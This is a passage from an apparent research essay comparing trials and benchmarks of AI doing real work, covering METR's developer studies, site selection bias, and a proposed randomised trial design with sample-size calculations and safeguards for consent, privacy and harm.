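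Outsourced work seems to have been easier to cut. Nine companies reduced their use of outside suppliers for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site. A contract with a supplier often covers a single type of task, so a company can end it without having to reassign an employee's other tasks. That fits the idea that bundling tasks into jobs protects employees for a while, though nine companies are too few to establish it.

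Of the AI uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised output and 19% cut costs. Counting only lost positions in a trial would therefore miss most of the benefits these companies got from AI.

All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers. The sample leaves out businesses that tried its AI and gave up, or never found a use for it, so the two-thirds figure is probably too high for companies in general. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety and did not intend them to be representative. They ranged from AI startups to trucking firms and publishers. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it would like employers to see AI as useful and employees not to see it as a threat.

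The interviews have no comparison group either. When a manager says the company would have hired ten more people without AI, nobody can check this. Slow sales or high interest rates might have stopped the hiring anyway, and AI is a more flattering explanation. Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census", which seems about right. It shows that companies can reduce their need for labour without an AI that can do a whole job, but it doesn't show how much labour AI has replaced.

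Anthropic's study of its own workforce has more detail but covers an even less typical employer. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions now make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge than before. Autonomy and judgement are close to the qualities that CoworkerBench found weakest in AI. Output per person rose as employees adopted new AI tools, but employees weren't randomly assigned to adopt them.

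If companies hire fewer juniors, they may eventually run short of people who can do the remaining work. Neely points out that junior analysts learn to question results by writing and defending their own queries. Someone who has never built a television schedule may be slow to notice that an AI has promised a slot it shouldn't have. Huxiu reports that some law firms are trying to address this by having junior lawyers review AI drafts with senior ones, so that the juniors still learn what a bad draft looks like.

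## How the trials compare, and a design that combines them

No two of the nine cases so far have the same design, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The last column of the table gives the widest claim that each case supports.

| Case | Who chose the tasks | Comparator | Supervision level | Who bore failures | Outcome measured | Widest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military job tests | Mostly experts, after removing dangerous and expensive tasks | Other service members | Examiners watched | Nobody outside the test | Steps done correctly | A sample of tasks can rank people on the testable part of a job |
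| GDPval | Experts, in digital occupations with high total pay | Professionals' files for the same tasks | None | Nobody | Experts' preference between unlabelled files | AI can match professionals on self-contained computer tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Researchers, from freelancers' past projects | The freelancer's version | None by people | Nobody | Whether a client would accept the work | AI can complete about one in six of the selected projects |
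| Online retailer | Managers | Existing practice, sometimes no service at all | Varied by use | Customers, sellers and the retailer | Mostly sales | AI can raise sales in several text-based uses at one firm |
| AI interviewers | The recruitment company | Recruiters with the same guide | None during the interview, but recruiters decided whom to hire | Applicants and the company | Offers, job starts and retention | AI can interview for entry-level jobs as well as recruiters do |
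| Alibaba | The company | Workers without the AI | A worker could take over at any time | Customers | Length, ratings and repeat contacts | A supervised AI can shorten standard chats, though customers like them less |
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | None | People checked purchases and undid bad deals | The shop | Profit | AI can run a small shop with a lot of help |
| Utah prescribing | Companies, with state approval | Physicians' judgement of the same cases | Review of every case, then of fewer | Patients, if reviewers miss an error | Mostly agreement with physicians | AI usually agrees with physicians about renewing selected drugs |
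| CoworkerBench | Researchers, from AI-written candidates | Professionals new to the company | None | Nobody | Checks passed in each run | AI can get through difficult simulated workdays, but not reliably |

### Breadth and realism

So far, the tests that cover more occupations have been less realistic. GDPval and CoworkerBench cover 44 and 60 occupations, but no customer or employer suffers when the AI fails. The trials on real work covered between one and seven uses of AI, each at a single organisation. The Remote Labor Index falls in between, because clients paid for most of the original projects but never saw the AI's versions. Trials on real work are narrower largely because they need permission. A benchmark's designers can add an occupation by hiring a few experts, while the people running a field trial have to find another employer who will let an AI deal with its customers.

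Supervision also tends to increase with the harm a failure could do. In Utah and at Alibaba, where mistakes could hurt people outside the company, somebody checked the AI's work or could take over. The retailer's AI often worked alone, but a badly rewritten search term does very little harm. None of the nine cases combines a wide range of tasks, no supervision and failures with serious consequences for real people, although an economically general system would have to handle all three.

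The task samples are biased in different directions too. The retailer's managers picked the uses that looked most promising, which favours the AI. Barres and colleagues chose CoworkerBench's tasks partly for their difficulty, which counts against the AI. Averaging the two results wouldn't cancel the biases, because nobody knows how large they are.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Selection also happens during a trial, when people leave or hold back some of their work. Two studies by METR, a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, show how serious this can get. They tested whether AI speeds programmers up, not whether it can replace them, but the same problem would arise in a trial of replacement.

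*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software they already worked on. After the developers described each task, a computer randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The researchers checked 54 screen recordings and found cheating in only three.

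Even a clean design like this can't show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that AI could have saved time on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. Lijo also reanalysed the trial's data and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the method of averaging.

METR (2026) began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some also left tasks unfinished if the computer assigned those tasks to the group without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour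 to $50, which probably made all of these problems worse.

The developers who returned from the first study were now 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, and withholding a modest share of tasks can produce a large error. If AI saves 6% of the time on the tasks developers submit but would halve the time on the quarter they withhold, the true saving across all tasks is 17% (for tasks of equal length).

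There is some evidence that the missing tasks were unusual in this way. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. But developers were still willing to risk doing these tasks by hand, so 12% may be a poor estimate of the saving on the tasks they withheld.

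METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and having the researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### Firms that volunteer

Employers can refuse too, and those that agree may differ from the rest. Economists call this site selection bias. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measures it using 111 randomised trials of one programme, in which US energy companies sent households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the savings in the other 101. The predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, a large error for a programme that news reports credited with savings of about 2%.

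All ten trials were randomised and together included 508,000 households, so neither poor design nor chance explains the error. Companies in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Companies also tended to start with the households that used the most energy and expand to the others later.

Firms that volunteer for AI trials probably have tidy records, standard procedures and engineers who can fix the system when it breaks. Alibaba, for instance, had built its own AI. The customers also matter, since Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, found larger gains at the online retailer among newer and less active customers. A shop with mostly regular customers might therefore gain less.

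The bias can also run the other way. Allcott notes that an innovative organisation may already have other effective programmes, which leave less for a new one to improve. Taobao's older chatbot, for example, dealt with some of the easiest enquiries before any reached Alibaba's agent.

Randomised trials are still useful despite this. In Allcott's data, trials at other sites predicted a site's results better than non-randomised estimates from the site itself. But those trials tested letters about energy use, which are harmless. In *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, Ahlin (2023) argues that when sites might see a treatment as risky, a randomised trial may be worse than an ordinary statistical analysis at estimating the average effect across all sites. An AI that talks to customers unsupervised seems closer to that case.

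### Building a combined trial

A better trial would cover a broad range of work, as the benchmarks do, and track the consequences of that work, as the field trials do. It would start by drawing 20 occupations at random, with each occupation's chance of selection proportional to its total pay. General and operations managers, for example, would be 265 times as likely to be selected as concierges. Each selected occupation could then contribute the same number of tasks, because the draw already accounts for pay. If the designers leave out manual occupations, their conclusion would apply only to work at a computer.

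Next, they would invite randomly chosen employers of people in those occupations, and publish how many refused and how those employers differed from the ones that agreed. Refusals could be very common. Allcott cites a US evaluation of job training that approached 200 sites, of which 16 agreed. Random invitations wouldn't prevent refusals, but they would let readers see how selective the final sample was.

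The tasks would come from each employer's records, such as support tickets, e-mails and project files. As in the military's best proposals, a computer would draw them at random, so that neither managers nor staff could hold back the awkward ones. The designers have to decide whether to sample tasks or working time. Someone who does 90 five-minute tasks and ten five-hour tasks in a month spends 87% of the time on the long ones, but a random draw of tasks would mostly pick short ones. Records also miss phone calls and conversations in corridors. Observers could estimate how much work leaves no record by checking what staff are doing at random moments.

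A computer would then assign each task to one of three arms:

- A person who normally does such work, with their usual tools
- The AI alone
- The AI with a human reviewer, who may correct or redo its work

Researchers would count every task in the arm it was assigned to, even if the AI crashed, the customer demanded a person or an employee never finished. "Usual tools" now often include AI, and METR's experience suggests that many people would refuse to work without it. Comparing the AI with people who use AI suits both an employer's decision and a definition based on the people who now do the work. Researchers would have to report which AI those people used, since the human standard will keep rising as their tools improve.

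The review arm needs care because reviewers' expectations affect how they check. In an experiment, Lijo had AI reviewers check drafts containing nine figures from company filings. A reviewer that knew the true error rate let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of the drafts. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a trial should tell them only what they would know in ordinary use. It should also record how long they spend on each task.

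Once the work is finished, experts from the occupation would judge whether each result is acceptable, without knowing which arm it came from. They would miss some problems that show up later, so the trial should also track repeat enquiries, returned goods and corrections for several months.

The experts would also estimate the loss from each failure. Lijo suggests reporting the break-even loss per error, measured in working time, instead of assigning one value to all errors. If the AI saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even loss is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. An employer who would need less than ten hours to deal with such an error gains from using the AI. This works only if the experts look for errors as carefully in the human arm as in the AI arms, because people also make mistakes that nobody notices.

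Finally, the AI should attempt a random subset of the tasks three times. One attempt, chosen in advance, would count in the main comparison, and in live work customers would see only that one. The others would show whether the AI succeeds every time or only sometimes, as in CoworkerBench.

### How many tasks it would take

Suppose that experts accept 90% of the results from both the AI and people, and that the trial allows the AI to be up to five percentage points worse. The number of tasks for each group is then:

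*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 565

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an AI that is really five points worse than people to 2.5% (the one-sided significance level). The 0.84 gives an AI that is as good as people an 80% chance of passing (80% power). With two groups, each occupation needs about 1,130 tasks, and 20 occupations need about 22,600. Adding a review arm the same size as each of the other groups brings the total to about 33,900.

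Employers would have needed most of this work done anyway, so the main extra expense is assessing the results. Graders in *GDPval* took roughly an hour per result. At an hour each, one person would need more than 11 years of full-time work to judge 22,600 results once.

The calculation also uses an optimistic acceptance rate of 90% for the AI's work. If experts accept 89%, each group needs about 920 tasks, and at 88% it needs about 1,700. An AI that equals people in all 20 occupations would, on average, pass in only 16, because each test has a one-in-five chance of failing to show that they are equal. Raising the chance of passing in all 20 to 80% would take about 52,000 tasks.

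The 565 human results in each occupation should come from many people. If three accountants produced them all, the trial would mostly show how the AI compares with those three.

### Pairing and pooling

The designers can reduce these numbers by having a person and the AI do the same tasks, as GDPval does. Suppose that both fail on 5% of tasks, only the AI fails on another 5%, and only the person fails on another 5%. Each still has a 90% success rate, but they differ on only 10% of tasks, compared with 18% if their failures were unrelated. The number of tasks per occupation is then:

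*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 314

That makes 628 attempts per occupation instead of 1,130. If the AI and the person fail on unrelated tasks, pairing doesn't reduce the number of attempts, but it still halves the number of tasks the trial needs.

Pairing works for a report, which two authors can write separately, but not for a conversation with an angry customer, which would be different the second time. Even with reports, the employer will normally use only one version, so nobody learns what the other would have led to, and the field trial becomes more like a benchmark.

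Pooling the occupations reduces the number of tasks far more. To test only whether the AI matches people on average over the 20 occupations, each group needs 565 tasks in total, or about 28 per occupation. But the confidence interval for any one occupation would then extend about 16 points either way, and the average could hide very poor results in a few occupations. An AI that matched people in 18 occupations and was 40 points worse in the other two would be only four points worse on average, which is within the margin.

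Sampling only 20 occupations creates a further problem if they are meant to represent the whole economy. If the gap between the AI and people varies across occupations with a standard deviation of ten points, the random choice of 20 occupations alone causes too much uncertainty, no matter how many tasks are tested in each. With 50 occupations, about 31 tasks per group in each would be enough.

| Design | Attempts, without the review arm | What it can show | Main assumption |
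|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test in each of 20 occupations | 22,600 | Which of the 20 the AI passes in | Results are independent |
| The same with paired tasks | 12,560 | The same | AI and people often fail on the same tasks |
| One pooled test of 20 occupations | 1,130 | The average for those 20 | The average is what matters |
| One pooled test of 50 occupations | 3,100 | The average for the economy | The gap varies by about ten points between occupations |

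The design in the last row seems the most efficient way to test economic generality. It spreads a modest number of tasks over many occupations, and the designers could add more tasks in any occupation where the AI seems to do badly. An employer choosing an AI accountant would still want the full 1,130 accounting tasks.

Forecasts of how long tasks will take can also help when the outcome is time. In METR's first study, developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks took. Adjusting for such forecasts could remove roughly a third of the variation, so a trial could use about a third fewer tasks. The forecasts would help less in predicting whether a result is acceptable.

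None of these samples is large enough to rule out rare disasters. By the 3/*n* rule, 565 results without a disaster would still be compatible with a disaster rate as high as one in 190.

### Consent, privacy and harm

Staff and customers should agree to take part before the computer assigns their tasks. Refusals then don't make the two groups differ, so the comparison stays fair, although it leaves out the people who object most strongly to AI. Customers who agree should still be able to ask for a person later, as patients can in Utah's pilots. Each such request would count as work that the AI didn't complete.

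Privacy is harder to reconcile with random sampling. OpenAI avoided the problem in GDPval by leaving out tasks with personal data, but such tasks are a large part of work in hospitals, banks and personnel departments. A combined trial could keep the AI and the assessors inside each employer's own systems and share only the scores. Utah does something similar. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that companies report how their AI performed, but that these reports are not a way to submit identifiable patient records.

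To limit harm, a person could initially approve each result in the AI-alone arm before release. Assessors would judge the AI's original version, so the approval wouldn't improve its score. The AI would work unsupervised in each occupation only after meeting a standard set in advance. For example, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 cases in Legion Health's pilot, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. An AI whose true agreement rate was exactly 98%, just short of the standard, would still pass the first stage about 44% of the time.

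For some work, such as surgery or air traffic control, no early record would justify letting the AI act alone. The organisers could still assess what the AI would have done, but they could not observe the consequences. Wherever the AI does act, the organisers should have insurance before the first task, as Utah's companies must, and a simple way to compensate people.

The model may also change during the trial. If tasks go to the AI and to people over the same weeks, a change won't make the comparison unfair, but the result will reflect a mixture of two versions. The supplier should therefore agree to keep one version available, and the testers should analyse the results from each version separately if the version changes anyway.

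A fixed version soon goes out of date, though. The organisers could keep the tasks secret and give them to each new model, at least where experts can judge the result from a file. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects private, partly to stop developers training on them. The organisers would then need to repeat the live part of the trial less often, to check that scores on the stored tasks still predict what happens at work.

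### Trials still awaiting results

Researchers have registered several trials of workplace agents, but none comes close to the combined design. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) describes a trial at a large company that expected about 2,000 of its 7,000 staff to volunteer. The trial randomly assigns volunteers to four treatments and compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally built agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot. The main outcome is the quality of the work. Every participant uses some form of AI, so the trial can show which kind helps most but not whether an agent could do the work alone. The volunteers may also be the employees who like AI best.

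The experiment was scheduled for February 2026, and no results seem to have appeared. The registry's status labels are little help in checking this, because the entry for the AI interview trial, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), is still labelled "in development" although the results are out.

*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a trial running at a consulting firm until July 2027. The firm invited about 5,000 employees to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. In a randomly chosen half of the teams, employees can earn recognition and promotion opportunities for the agents they create. The main outcome is whether employees sign up, so this trial won't measure how well the agents work either. It is still relevant to who drops out, because Cullen and Perez-Truglia expect only 10–20% of those invited to respond to the survey.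 They also suggest that some employees will hold back knowledge out of worry about their careers. A trial that gives an AI only what staff have chosen to write down could therefore underestimate what the AI would do if it also had the knowledge they held back.
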